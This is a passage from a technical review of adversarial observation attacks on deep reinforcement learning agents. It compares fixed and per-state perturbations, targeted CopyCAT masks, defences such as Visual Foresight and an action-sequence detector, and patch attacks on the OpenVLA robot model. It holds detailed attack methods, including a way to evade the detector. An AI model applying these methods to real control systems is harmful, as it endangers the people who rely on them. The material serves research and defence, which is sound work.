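The proof shows why a fixed perturbation can be very harmful while noise is harmless, but the harmful direction it uses is w_b, which C&W would not return. Suppose the weight vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to each other. In a state where the agent prefers a and the nearest alternative is b, C&W finds the direction w_b − w_a. In another state, where the agent prefers a third action, the cosine between that perturbation and the gradient towards b is 0.5. With equal margins, the perturbation must therefore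 be twice as long as one recomputed for that state. In states where the agent already prefers b, the fixed perturbation only strengthens that preference.

Doubling the perturbation's length is a modest increase, so a perturbation taken from a single state should transfer well in a linear policy unless the agent already prefers action b in many states. If the BankHeist agent were close to linear, C&W's near-total failure in that game would be hard to explain, except perhaps if b were a harmless action. More likely, the direction of the network's gradients changed from one state to the next, which the proof rules out by assuming fixed weights.

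### Agents trained to resist perturbations

Korkmaz also tested perturbations from normally trained agents on agents trained with SA-DDQN, a method by Zhang and colleagues that penalises the network during training if a small perturbation could make another action look better than the preferred one. Here the perturbation has to transfer to a different network as well as to different states. Its impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner, while the impact of noise never exceeded 0.061. A perturbation from another game, CrazyClimber, had a larger impact in RoadRunner (0.546) than one from RoadRunner itself.

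Korkmaz's conclusion that the two kinds of agent "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions" doesn't follow from the experiment. A large enough perturbation can do great damage even if its cosine with the second agent's gradient is small. SA-DDQN is also meant to protect against changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Korkmaz limited only the perturbation's Euclidean length, so a sparse perturbation may well have exceeded 1/255 at the pixels it changed.

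Korkmaz's other papers give a more mixed account. The 2021 study found that this kind of training removes some sensitivities and creates others. In BankHeist, both agents had a similar sensitive patch, but the patches were 3 pixels apart in one direction and 6 in the other, so a perturbation aimed at one patch would largely miss the other. The 2023 paper describes the shared directions as similar and in some cases identical. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) calls the sensitive patterns of SA-DDQN agents "disjoint" from those of normally trained ones. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the length of the gradient also varied much more between states after SA-DDQN training, so a fixed perturbation might work in the most sensitive states and fail in the others.

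### Comparing the gradients themselves

The 2024 study comes closest to measuring how well the gradients of different states agree. Korkmaz recorded the gradient g of the loss in every state of a set S, collected over ten episodes, and found the unit vector z_S that maximises the average of (z · g)². This is the single direction that best fits the gradients in S. To compare it with the best direction from another set S′, Korkmaz calculated

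Λ = average over S of (z_S′ · g)² ÷ average over S of (z_S · g)²

If Λ is 1, the direction from S′ fits the gradients in S as well as their own best direction does. In the first column of results below, S and S′ both come from normal episodes. In the other two columns, S′ comes from episodes in which the agent was under a recomputed attack.

| Game | Normal play | Under C&W | Under ENR |
|---|---|---|---|
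| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

In normal play, the best direction is therefore largely the same from one set of episodes to the next in three of the games. During an attack, it changes a lot in every game except Freeway. This may be because the attacked agent visits different states, because the perturbations alter the gradients, or both. A perturbation calculated in normal play may therefore work less well in the states the agent reaches once the attack has begun.

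Λ can be high even when two individual states have little in common. In the earlier worked example, the shared part made up only a fifth of each gradient's squared length, and a perturbation from one state had to be five times as large in another. With a few thousand states in each set, Λ would still be close to 1, because both sets would yield nearly the same shared direction. The share of the gradients' average squared length that the best direction accounts for would show the difference, since it would be only about 0.2 in the example. Korkmaz had everything needed to calculate this share but does not report it.

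Squaring also removes the sign, so Λ can be high even if a fixed perturbation along the shared direction helps the attack in some states and hinders it in others.

Λ also does not predict the damage in the 2022 experiment. Of the three games in both studies, Pong has the lowest agreement between normal episodes and the highest single-state impact with either method, while BankHeist has the highest agreement and the lowest impact. Three games are too few to establish a pattern, and the two studies may have used different agents. But the mismatch is plausible, since Λ doesn't measure how much reward the agent loses from each changed action. In Pong, the agent loses a point with every ball it misses, so a perturbation that changes only a few actions in each rally can bring the score close to its minimum.

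## Can one perturbation computed from many states replace recomputation?

An attacker who records a whole episode in advance can fit one perturbation to hundreds of states instead of a single state. With a budget of 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, Tekgul and colleagues did almost as much damage to most of their Atari agents this way as by recomputing the perturbation for every state. Fixed perturbations did worse in an earlier test by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, the first version of their *CopyCAT* paper. In that test, fixed perturbations needed at least five times the budget of recomputed ones, and some had no effect.

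### Fitting the perturbation to an episode

Tekgul and colleagues assume an attacker who has a copy of the agent's network but cannot pause the game, return to an earlier state or write to the agent's memory. The attacker watches the agent play one episode, saves every state and discards those in which the choice of action matters little. To do this, the attacker passes each state's Q-values through a softmax, calculates the variance of the resulting probabilities and keeps the states whose variance is at least the episode's average. In these states, the agent's preferred action tends to lead the others by a large margin, so it is harder to change, but changing it affects the score more.

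The perturbation η starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the saved states one at a time. If adding η already changes the agent's action, the attacker moves on to the next state. Otherwise the attacker looks for the smallest addition to η that does change it, using DeepFool, a method from image classification. In terms of the flip condition, DeepFool takes the step

Δη = w · m ÷ ‖w‖²

where m is the agent's margin over the nearest alternative action and w is the gradient of the gap between the two, both calculated at s + η. This step would reach the decision boundary if the network were linear. Since it isn't, one step may fall short, and DeepFool repeats it until the action changes. The attacker adds the result to η and cuts back any pixel change larger than ε.

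An addition to η that changes the action in one state can undo the change in another, so the attacker makes several passes over the saved states. The attacker stops when η changes the action in 95% of them, or after a maximum number of passes. This method uses the perturbation budget only for states where η does not yet change the action, whereas averaging gradients gives weight to every state.

For agents that output action probabilities, the attacker copies the critic, a network that estimates the value of a state. Tekgul and colleagues write that the attacker can obtain action values from the critic, but they don't explain how a network that receives only the state can assign different values to different actions.

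### One pattern or four

A fixed perturbation, called a universal adversarial perturbation (UAP), can take two forms because each state is a stack of four frames. UAP-S has a different pattern for each frame, and UAP-O repeats the same pattern four times. UAP-O averages the gradient w over the four frames before each DeepFool step, which weakens the step whenever the four parts of the gradient differ. If they are equally long and perpendicular to each other, a step that would have reached the decision boundary covers only a quarter of the distance. This may be why UAP-O took longer to compute. For the DQN agent in Pong, it took 138 seconds on average, and UAP-S took 36.

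Tekgul and colleagues also tested a simpler method, OSFW(U). It averages the gradients of an episode's first k states, as Xiao and colleagues did, but it uses a recorded episode, so the same perturbation can be used in every later game. It changes each pixel by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the average gradient. Like UAP-S, it has a separate pattern for each of the four frames.

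The attacker can apply these separate patterns without access to the agent's memory only because of how the paper constructs states. The agent receives a new state every fourth frame, made up of the latest four frames, so each frame belongs to only one state and the attacker can add the four patterns in rotation. In the more common set-up, successive states share three frames, and each frame keeps its pattern as it moves through the stack. The patterns would then be in the right positions in only one state out of four, unless the attacker rewrote the stored frames. UAP-O avoids this problem because it adds the same pattern to every frame.

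### Damage in Pong, Breakout and Freeway

Tekgul and colleagues attacked nine agents, one for each combination of three games (Pong, Breakout and Freeway) and three training algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). PPO, like A2C, learns action probabilities. The researchers tested perturbation budgets of up to 0.01 and averaged the return over ten episodes, with different random seeds for training and evaluation.

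Recomputed FGSM was the strongest attack, and UAP-S came second for almost every agent. At budgets of 0.004 (about one grey level) and above, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine cases. FGSM can remove at most the whole return, so UAP-S retained more than half of FGSM's effect at 0.004, assuming that a Pong score of −21 counts as a complete loss. UAP-O and OSFW(U) were about equally effective, and the paper describes UAP-O as effective from 0.006. Random noise did little damage at any of these budgets.

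At a budget of 0.01, every attack brought the return close to its minimum, except against the PPO agent in Freeway. In some episodes OSFW(U) changed only 20% to 30% of that agent's actions, and the agent's score stayed high. The table shows the scores of two DQN agents at the same budget. OSFW is the original attack of Xiao and colleagues, which computes a new average in each episode.

| Attack at ε = 0.01 | Pong | Freeway | Retained effect in Freeway |
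|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 34.0 | |
| FGSM, recomputed | −21.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 2.1 | 0.94 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 4.0 | 0.88 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The scores in the table are too close to the minimum to show how much larger a fixed perturbation has to be than a recomputed one. The return curves show that FGSM has an advantage at smaller budgets, but the paper does not give the numbers behind the curves.

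Methods with the same budget can produce perturbations of different sizes. FGSM and OSFW(U) change nearly every pixel by the full ε, while UAP-S and UAP-O search for small changes and stop once they fool the agent in 95% of the saved states. UAP-S and UAP-O can therefore leave part of the budget unused, which may explain why the simpler OSFW(U) did slightly better than UAP-S in Freeway. Increasing the budget from 0.02 to 0.05 did not help UAP-S there, as the agent scored 0.1 at the smaller budget and 2.2 at the larger one.

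The test episodes may also have looked much like the recorded one. Tekgul and colleagues note that episodes of the same Atari game differ little. They suspected that OSFW(U) depends on this similarity more than UAP-S does, and tested OSFW(U) on VGG-16, an image classifier, with a budget of 10 grey levels. It fooled the classifier on at most 30% of the test photographs, compared with a rate of 78% that they cite from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose image-by-image method is the basis of UAP-S.

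The gap fits their suspicion, since the gradients of unrelated photographs may largely cancel when averaged. But the two figures come from different experiments, and photographs differ from game states in many ways. A game with more varied scenes would be a better test.

### How often the action changes

The 2022 version of the paper reports returns under attack, but few flip rates. Tekgul and Asokan (2023) measured flip rates in *FLARE* to identify stolen agents. A stolen copy should respond to a fixed perturbation as the original does, while an independently trained agent should not. To test a suspected agent, the owner adds the perturbation to its states for 40 steps and compares its actions with the original's.

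They built one kind of perturbation with the state-by-state method behind UAP-S. They built the other by averaging the gradients of randomly chosen states from one episode, with an extra term to keep the perturbation from working on independently trained agents. The table shows the share of states in which each kind changed the original agent's action. Each entry is a range because the paper gives separate figures for states in which a slightly retrained copy of the agent chose the same action as the original before the perturbation and states in which it did not.

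| Agent | State by state | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 79–89% | 85–95% |
| Pong, DQN | 55–69% | 89–93% |
| Pong, PPO | 82–86% | 90–91% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 76–91% | 64–68% |

These rates are high, but the budget was 0.05, or nearly 13 grey levels, five times the largest in the main Atari experiments of Tekgul and colleagues. Tekgul and Asokan also kept only perturbations that reached a minimum flip rate on a test episode, so an unselected perturbation would probably do worse. In Ms. Pac-Man, three of the four flip rates varied widely, with standard deviations of 32 to 42 percentage points. The scene there depends on the positions of several enemies, so a fixed perturbation may work in some parts of the game and fail in others.

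For the DQN agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the state-by-state method found no working perturbation at a budget of 0.05, while averaging the gradients produced usable ones. Averaging is therefore not always the weaker method when scenes vary, although the results on photographs suggest it is. Tekgul and Asokan think the state-by-state method fails to transfer to retrained agents because it pushes states only just past the nearest decision boundary, while the averaged perturbation uses the full budget and pushes many states towards the same action. This might also help the averaged perturbation keep working when the state changes.

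Applying these perturbations for forty steps did little lasting harm. On Korkmaz's scale, the average impact was 0.22 in Pong and 0.02 in Ms. Pac-Man. Even a perturbation that changes most of the agent's actions has to be applied for much of the game, or at the right moment, to ruin the score.

### Why an earlier test needed larger budgets

Hussenot and colleagues attacked DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Space Invaders, Pong, Air Raid and HERO. They changed only the observations, not stored frames, and expressed perturbation budgets in grey levels. For the L2 norm, a budget of ε allowed perturbations up to the Euclidean length of one that changes every pixel by ε.

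Recomputing the perturbation for each observation cut Rainbow's score in Space Invaders by more than half with a budget of 0.1, and reduced it to the level of random play with 0.2. A fixed perturbation, made by averaging the gradients over one episode, needed an L2 budget of 1 to have the same effect on Rainbow. Against DQN in Space Invaders, it needed about 2, according to *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a workshop paper on the same attacks by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin. Across the four games, typical budgets were 0.2 for recomputed perturbations and 1.5 for fixed ones.

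In this work's results, recomputed perturbations degrade performance more than constant ones, though the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites it as showing the opposite. A constant perturbation can ruin the score and still be too faint to notice, but it has to be several times as large as a recomputed one.

In the earlier worked example, an attacker who averages over very many states needs 1 ÷ √p times the budget, where p is the share of each gradient's squared length that all states have in common. A budget ratio of 5 would imply a p of 4%, and a ratio of 10 would imply 1%, both well below the 20% in the example. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment measured when the score collapsed, not when individual actions flipped.

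The L∞ results are harder to reconcile. In Space Invaders, fixed L∞ perturbations did little damage at budgets of up to 3 grey levels. OSFW(U) also uses the sign of an averaged gradient, but it ruined the performance of most of Tekgul and colleagues' agents at 2.55 grey levels.

One possible reason lies in how Hussenot and colleagues scaled the average. Both of their papers give the formula

η = ε · sign(sum of the gradients)

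which changes nearly every pixel by the full ε. But where the workshop paper reports the experiments, it describes averaging the separate perturbations and rescaling the result to norm ε. With the L∞ norm, this rescaling gives the full ε only to the pixel with the most consistent sign. Suppose one pixel has the same sign in every state, while a typical pixel has the same sign in 60% of them. The typical pixel's average is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so a budget of 3 grey levels changes it by only 0.6. With the L2 norm, the rescaled perturbation always has the full permitted length. If the experiments were done this way, the L∞ perturbations may have failed because they were so small.

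Hussenot and colleagues also computed the gradients under slightly different conditions from those of the attack. They computed each gradient for the newest frame, with the earlier frames clean, but during the attack every frame in the stack contained the perturbation. OSFW(U) computes gradients for all four frames, although it too uses clean states.

Their episodes probably also varied more because they used sticky actions, which make the game repeat the agent's previous action at random. Hussenot and colleagues report results for fixed L∞ perturbations only on Space Invaders, which Tekgul and colleagues did not use. Running both versions of the averaging on the same agents would show which of these differences matters.

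### Simulated robots

Tekgul and colleagues also attacked PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained to control two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. These agents receive a single set of body measurements instead of a stack of frames, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack. Because the agents' actions are continuous forces, the attacker has no list of actions to compare, so all the attacks tried to lower the critic's estimate of how good the state is.

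In the humanoid, recomputed FGSM did the most damage. In the walker, the fixed UAP-S perturbation did more damage than FGSM at budgets of 0.12 and above. These budgets are not comparable with those for pixels. All the attacks needed budgets of about 0.2 to be effective, because lowering the critic's estimate does not necessarily change the agent's action. So the walker result shows that a fixed perturbation can beat a weak recomputed attack. Tekgul and colleagues suggest attacking the policy network directly, which would be a fairer test of reuse, but they did not try it.

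### An agent with a longer memory

An agent can also carry information from many earlier frames. DreamerV3 updates an internal memory with each new image, so a perturbation can affect decisions long after the frame that contained it. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared several attacks on DreamerV3 at a budget of 24 grey levels, starting at step 200 of each episode. In the table, the recomputed attack changes the agent's action probabilities as much as possible in each frame, and the fixed attack is their own version of the universal attack. Crafter is a survival game in which the agent earns points for achievements.

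| Task | No attack | Recomputed | Fixed | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, seen through a camera | 952 | 935 | 731 | 12.6 |
| Pong | 21 | 7 | 18 | 0.21 |
| Crafter | 10.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 1.5 |

The ratio of 12.6 is high because the recomputed attack reduced the walker's reward by only 2%. Pong is more informative because the recomputed attack did substantial damage there. The fixed perturbation did about a fifth as much, even though its budget was more than nine times the 0.01 that was enough against DQN. DreamerV3's memory may help it ignore a pattern that never changes, but the attacks also differed. Wang and colleagues fitted their perturbation with averaged gradients and did not filter states by importance.

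The evidence is weak. The table has no random-noise control. The scores are supposed to be averages over five episodes, but every Pong score in the paper is a whole number and all the Crafter scores differ by whole points, which would be unlikely for averages.

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested a compromise between fixed and recomputed perturbations. They first computed perturbations for 600 frames of normal play, each meant to lower the critic's estimate of future reward. An image has 12,288 inputs, but 32 directions accounted for more than 95% of the perturbations' total squared length. During the attack, they kept these directions fixed and recomputed only how much of each to add. This left the Pong agent with 3 points, compared with 18 under the single fixed perturbation. In the walker, the reward fell to 704, and in Crafter the two attacks tied.

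This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring how much the useful directions overlap between an agent's states. Even a strong overlap need not make a single perturbation effective. If the 600 perturbations were spread evenly over the 32 directions, their typical cosine with any one of those directions would be only 1/√32, or about 0.18. The 600 frames came from one stretch of play, though, so neighbouring frames may account for much of the overlap.

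The compromise still requires gradients at every step, so it does not eliminate recomputation. However, the mix of patterns can change slowly. In the walker, giving the previous mix a weight of 75% reduced the loss of reward only from 26.8% to 26.1%.

### Is recomputing too slow?

Tekgul and colleagues argue for fixed perturbations partly because of their speed. An attacker must finish within the time between two frames, minus the agent's response time. But they measured FGSM and found that it easily meets this limit.

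| Agent | Time available | Recomputing with FGSM | Adding a stored perturbation | Fitting UAP-S in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 16.3 ms | 1.3 ms | 0.027 ms | 36 s |
| Pong, PPO | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 42 s |
| Pong, A2C | 15.7 ms | 2.1 ms | 0.027 ms | 11 s |
| Walker, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.31 ms | 0.029 ms | 9 s |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.9 ms | 0.35 ms | 0.024 ms | 36 s |

Adding a stored perturbation is up to 80 times faster than computing a new one with FGSM, but FGSM uses no more than 13% of the time available. At the speeds measured in Pong, ten gradient steps would take 13 to 21 milliseconds, so ten-step PGD would be borderline. Methods that take hundreds of steps would be far too slow.

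Query-based attacks are also too slow. *SEBA* (2025) lists two black-box attacks on image-based control tasks that need 202 and 400 queries per step. The agents in Pong took roughly 0.4 to 1 millisecond to respond, so 202 queries in a row would take at least 75 milliseconds. These times depend on the hardware and the algorithm. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image generator to produce perturbed states. It found that one sampling method was too slow for real-time attacks and that a much faster one was about as effective.

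Tekgul and colleagues accept in their conference slides that FGSM takes little compute, and object only that it requires rewriting the agent's memory. But an attacker can avoid this by recomputing the perturbation for the newest frame only, as Hussenot and colleagues did with budgets of 0.2 grey levels or less. So against networks of this size, a white-box attacker who sees each frame in time doesn't need a fixed perturbation to save time or to avoid rewriting memory. Its remaining advantage is that it works even if the attacker cannot see the frames or run the network during the game.

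### Defences that work against one kind and not the other

Tekgul and colleagues tested two existing defences on DQN agents. The first, Visual Foresight, predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. If the predicted frame and the real one lead to very different action values, the agent acts on the prediction. The second is Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial training, which was also used to train the SA-DDQN agents that Korkmaz tested. The table shows average scores in Pong, where both defended agents scored 21 without an attack.

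| ε | Defence | FGSM | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| 0.01 | State-adversarial training | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 0.02 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 9.4 | 5.3 | −20.5 |
| 0.02 | State-adversarial training | −14.6 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | Visual Foresight | 21.0 | 7.6 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| 0.05 | State-adversarial training | −21.0 | −20.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |

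Visual Foresight completely restored the score against recomputed FGSM, but had no effect against OSFW(U) at a budget of 0.01. The paper also describes it as effective against UAP-S, which overstates the result in Pong, where the agent recovered only about half of the lost points at that budget. The pattern was similar in Freeway, where the defended agent at 0.02 scored 32.6 under FGSM, 24.0 under UAP-S and 4.4 under OSFW(U), compared with 32 without an attack.

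Tekgul and Asokan attribute the failure to the frames from which the defence makes its predictions. A fixed perturbation adds the same pattern to all of them, so the predicted frame can lead to the same wrong action as the real one, even if the defence detects the attack.

The success against FGSM would show that old FGSM perturbations no longer work in the next state only if the earlier frames contained FGSM perturbations and the predictor reproduced them. Tekgul and colleagues don't report whether either was the case. The predictor may instead smooth out noise that changes from frame to frame.

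State-adversarial training protects more evenly against the two kinds of attack. The agents had trained against changes of up to about 0.004. In Pong, the defence held at 0.01 but failed at 0.02, where the fixed perturbations did somewhat more damage than FGSM. FGSM's results varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. In Freeway, the defended agent kept at least 29.4 of its 30 points at 0.02 and fell to about 21 under every attack at 0.05. Tekgul and colleagues report that training with larger perturbations, which might have extended the protection, led to poor performance.

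They also propose a detector that looks for unusual sequences of actions and doesn't use the image. From 12 normal episodes, it learns how likely each action is given the previous one. It uses another 24 to set a threshold for how far a new episode may differ from this pattern. It raises an alarm if the difference stays above the threshold for long enough.

In Pong, the detector caught all five attacks on all three agents without a false alarm. In Freeway, it did so for 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and agent, but it missed half of the episodes under OSFW against the PPO agent because the attack changed too few actions. It was least reliable in Breakout, where an attacked agent can lose within 112 steps, before the detector has collected enough actions. For the DQN agent in Breakout, about 30% of the detector's alarms were false under four of the attacks, and it caught only 20% of the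 episodes under OSFW(U).

Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings separately for each game and agent by searching for the best detection score, so the detector may do worse against an unfamiliar attack. In Pong it ignores the first 400 steps, during which the agent can lose several points. The paper still reports a losing rate of zero with the detector, because a game doesn't count as lost if the detector raises an alarm before the game ends.

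An attacker could also avoid detection by perturbing fewer states. Tekgul and colleagues expect this to weaken the attack, but the effect may be small. Lin and colleagues' timed attack perturbed only a quarter of the steps and did as much damage as perturbing every step, although it computed a new perturbation each time.

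## Can a fixed perturbation force a chosen action in every state?

Hussenot and colleagues computed one fixed perturbation per action in advance for three Atari games. With a large enough perturbation budget, the agent took the action they wanted more than 99% of the time. The fixed perturbations in the previous section only had to stop the agent from taking its preferred action.

### What makes a chosen action harder to force

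To force action b, the attacker has to lift b above every other action, and a fixed η has to do so in every state s:

∇ₛ[Q(s, b) − Q(s, a)] · η > Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) for every a ≠ b

This is the earlier flip condition, applied to every rival of b instead of just one.

An attacker who recomputes the perturbation can use a different η in each state. Hussenot and colleagues conclude in their workshop paper, from experiments with such attacks, that a small perturbation can make the agent choose any action in any state. That doesn't mean the same perturbation makes it choose "left" in every state.

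Forcing a chosen action is in one respect easier than changing the agent's choice in every state. In the linear policy with two actions, changing the choice required opposite pushes on the two sides of the decision boundary. If the attacker wants "down" everywhere, the states where the agent already moves down need no push, so the required directions no longer conflict.

If a linear policy has more than two actions and their weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, adding a multiple of b's weight vector to the input raises b's score relative to every other action's. This perturbation needs to be at most √2 times as long as the best perturbation for a single state with the same gap. In a deep network, the gradients also change direction between states, so the fixed perturbation should need to be longer.

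### How CopyCAT works

The attack, CopyCAT, uses a second policy, the target policy, to pick the action a that the agent should take at each time step, given the current state of the game. The attacker adds the stored mask δₐ to the newest frame, and the agent then chooses an action as usual. The state affects the perturbation only through the choice of mask. An attacker who always wants the same action, such as doing nothing, needs only one mask and doesn't have to see the game.

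To fit each mask, Hussenot and colleagues recorded 10,000 observations of the agent's normal play and maximised the average of

log π(a | f(oₜ + δₐ, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)) − α‖δₐ‖₂, with ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

Here oₜ is the newest frame, and f stacks it with the earlier ones. The first term is high when the agent is likely to take action a. ε is the usual L∞ budget, and α sets the strength of the penalty on the mask's Euclidean length. The published formula has a plus sign before α, which would reward longer masks. The plus sign must be a mistake, because the masks worked better as α fell.

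The optimiser takes many small gradient steps, each on a batch of eight observations, and limits each pixel change to ε. It therefore searches for a compromise that works across the whole recording.

The masks are fitted under slightly different conditions from those of the attack. In the formula, the earlier frames in the stack are clean, but during the attack they contain masks too, possibly for three other actions. In the first version of the paper, Hussenot and colleagues accounted for this by adding random noise of up to 50 grey levels to the earlier frames. The published formula leaves out the noise, but the masks still worked.

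### Why the score should go up

In most experiments on this subject, a successful attack lowers the agent's score. Hussenot and colleagues instead attacked DQN agents to make them follow Rainbow's policy, in games where Rainbow scores higher. If the attack gives full control, the DQN agent should score as high as Rainbow.

Raising a score to a better player's level is a demanding test, because few disturbances can do it, while almost any large one can ruin a score. The share of matched actions is less informative on its own, because the two policies agree part of the time without any attack, and a few mismatches at the wrong moments can change the rest of the game. The score is also imperfect, since two policies can earn the same number of points in different ways.

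### Results on Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid

Hussenot and colleagues attacked five separately trained DQN agents in each game and ran 80 episodes per agent, using sticky actions to make the episodes differ. With ε of at least 0.04 and α below 10⁻⁶, the attacked agents' average score reached Rainbow's in all three games. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't state, 0.04 is about ten grey levels.

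For comparison, they recomputed a targeted FGSM perturbation for the newest frame at every step, using the same target policy. This matched at most about 75% of the target policy's actions in Space Invaders, and the score did not reach Rainbow's in any game.

At one setting, the masks made the agent take the chosen action 85% of the time, but the score stayed below Rainbow's. If mismatches were independent, an agent with an 85% match would make 30 decisions in a row without a mismatch only 0.8% of the time, compared with 74% for an agent with a 99% match. The mismatches may also fall on the decisions that matter most, because the agent's preferred action tends to have its largest lead there. A perturbation can ruin a game even if it fails in many states, but it has to work in nearly all of them to control the agent.

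The masks also worked in states that were not used to fit them. Hussenot and colleagues recorded only the DQN agent's own play, but under Rainbow's control the agent plays better and probably reaches situations that it rarely or never met before. This matters most in HERO, where the surroundings change as the player advances. The researchers suggest that each mask shifts all the observations together into a region where the agent takes one particular action. The fixed bonus in the linear policy works in much the same way, but they did not test whether this happens in the network.

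### Do fixed masks beat recomputed perturbations?

The fixed masks control the agent better than FGSM, which makes a perturbation for the current state, but they are also optimised more thoroughly. The masks come from many gradient steps on thousands of observations, while FGSM takes a single step. That step is often enough to change the agent's preferred action, but it may lead to an action other than the target, or overshoot the region where the agent prefers the target. As with untargeted attacks, the best fixed mask can't do better than the best perturbation for each state.

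Hussenot and colleagues also compared the attacks at equal Euclidean length, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, even where the gradient is close to zero. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the FGSM direction would have a cosine of only 0.8 with the gradient, and the cosine would be lower still if a few pixels dominated. The masks were fitted with a penalty on Euclidean length. In the paper's one illustrated example, a Space Invaders mask for "do nothing", the mask has a length of 0.78, while an FGSM perturbation with the same ε of 0.03 has a length of 2.52.

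The first version of the paper has a fairer comparison, because Hussenot and colleagues also recomputed the perturbation with several gradient steps per frame. With this method, the best scores came in episodes where more than 95% of the DQN agent's actions matched Rainbow's. The fixed masks in that version also produced a match rate above 95%. Both methods can therefore give nearly full control, and the fixed masks' large lead in the published version probably reflects the weakness of one-step FGSM.

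The recomputed perturbations were also much fainter. A budget of about 1.5 grey levels was enough to bring the DQN agent's score in Space Invaders close to Rainbow's. This budget allows a Euclidean norm of up to 84 × 1.5 = 126. The only fixed mask that the first version shows for this game has a norm of 353, 2.8 times as large, and changes some pixels by up to 75 grey levels. Hussenot and colleagues describe such masks as visible but too localised to affect a human player.

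The published masks, at about ten grey levels, are fainter than that, but their cap is still roughly seven times the recomputed budget. These ratios are rough because the two versions used different settings and nobody searched for the smallest mask that works. The ratio is similar for untargeted attacks, where the same researchers' fixed perturbation needed at least five times the recomputed budget.

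Hussenot and colleagues left the slower attacks that recompute the perturbation for each frame out of the published comparison because they judged such attacks impractical in real time. At the speeds Tekgul and colleagues measured, ten gradient steps per frame would be borderline for real-time use. CopyCAT uses fixed masks, but it saves less computation than one might expect because the attacker must still run the target policy on every frame to know which mask to add.

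### Untrained agents, hidden weights and photographs

Hussenot and colleagues also attacked untrained DQNs with random weights. On these networks, one-step FGSM steered the agent at least as well as the fixed masks in all three games. They conclude that untrained networks are easier to fool.

The first version gives the opposite impression. In it, the untrained agent needed a budget of 5 grey levels to reach Rainbow's score in Space Invaders, while the trained one came close with 1.5. Both results could hold if an untrained network behaves more like a linear function. The attacker might then need a larger perturbation, but a single gradient step would find the right direction. If so, FGSM does poorly on trained agents mostly because its single step gives a poor direction, and more gradient steps would help.

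In a black-box test on Air Raid, the attacker couldn't read the target agent's weights but had four other DQN agents trained on the game. Hussenot and colleagues fitted 100 masks per action to random mixtures of these four agents' predictions. They then queried the target agent to find the mask that worked best for each action, this time with random masks on the three earlier frames. The attack worked, though less well than with access to the weights. Hussenot and colleagues call the result preliminary. A mask that fails in this test may have failed to transfer between networks rather than between states.

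In the last test, they fitted one mask to 80 ImageNet photographs to make the classifier VGG-16 label every image "tiger shark". It worked on 90% of those photographs and on 88% of about 920 others. The small gap is good evidence that a targeted mask can generalise, since unrelated photographs have much less in common than frames of one game. But the paper doesn't give the mask's budget, so we can't tell how strong the mask had to be.

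### Later attacks on game and control agents

Two later targeted attacks on reinforcement learning agents went back to perturbations that depend on the current state. In *RAT* (2024), a trained adversary alters the agent's observations to guide it towards the behaviour of another policy. *RAT* calls its attack universal because it covers a range of behaviours and tasks, not because the perturbation is fixed. In one test in *SEBA*, a generator network turned each state into a perturbation meant to push one part of the agent's action, such as the force on one joint, into a chosen range. It succeeded substantially more often than PGD. Neither result shows whether a fixed mask would have been enough.

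### Fixed patches on robots

More recent work on fixed, action-specific perturbations mostly concerns robots that learn from recorded demonstrations instead of rewards. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) attacks OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The attack places a small, colourful patch in the camera's view. The patch can have any content, so the attack is limited by the patch's area and not by how much each pixel changes.

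OpenVLA outputs seven numbers per step: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The attackers fitted each patch to force either one of these numbers or all three position numbers to zero. The table shows how often the robot then failed its task, averaged over these eight targets. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four task groups.

| Task group | No patch | Random patch | Patch fitted on the Long tasks | Patch fitted on real-world images |
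|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15% | 29% | 99% | 90% |
| Object | 12% | 15% | 86% | 51% |
| Goal | 21% | 21% | 89% | 59% |
| Long | 46% | 48% | 98% | 79% |

Patches fitted on the Long tasks worked at least as well on the Spatial tasks and somewhat less well on the other two groups. Patches fitted on real-world images lost more of their effect but still did far more harm than a random patch. Each task group has its own version of OpenVLA, so some of the loss may come from the change of network rather than the change of scene.

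These figures also don't measure how often the patch forced the chosen value, because a robot that moves erratically fails too. But Wang and colleagues report that larger patches brought the robot's actions closer to the target.

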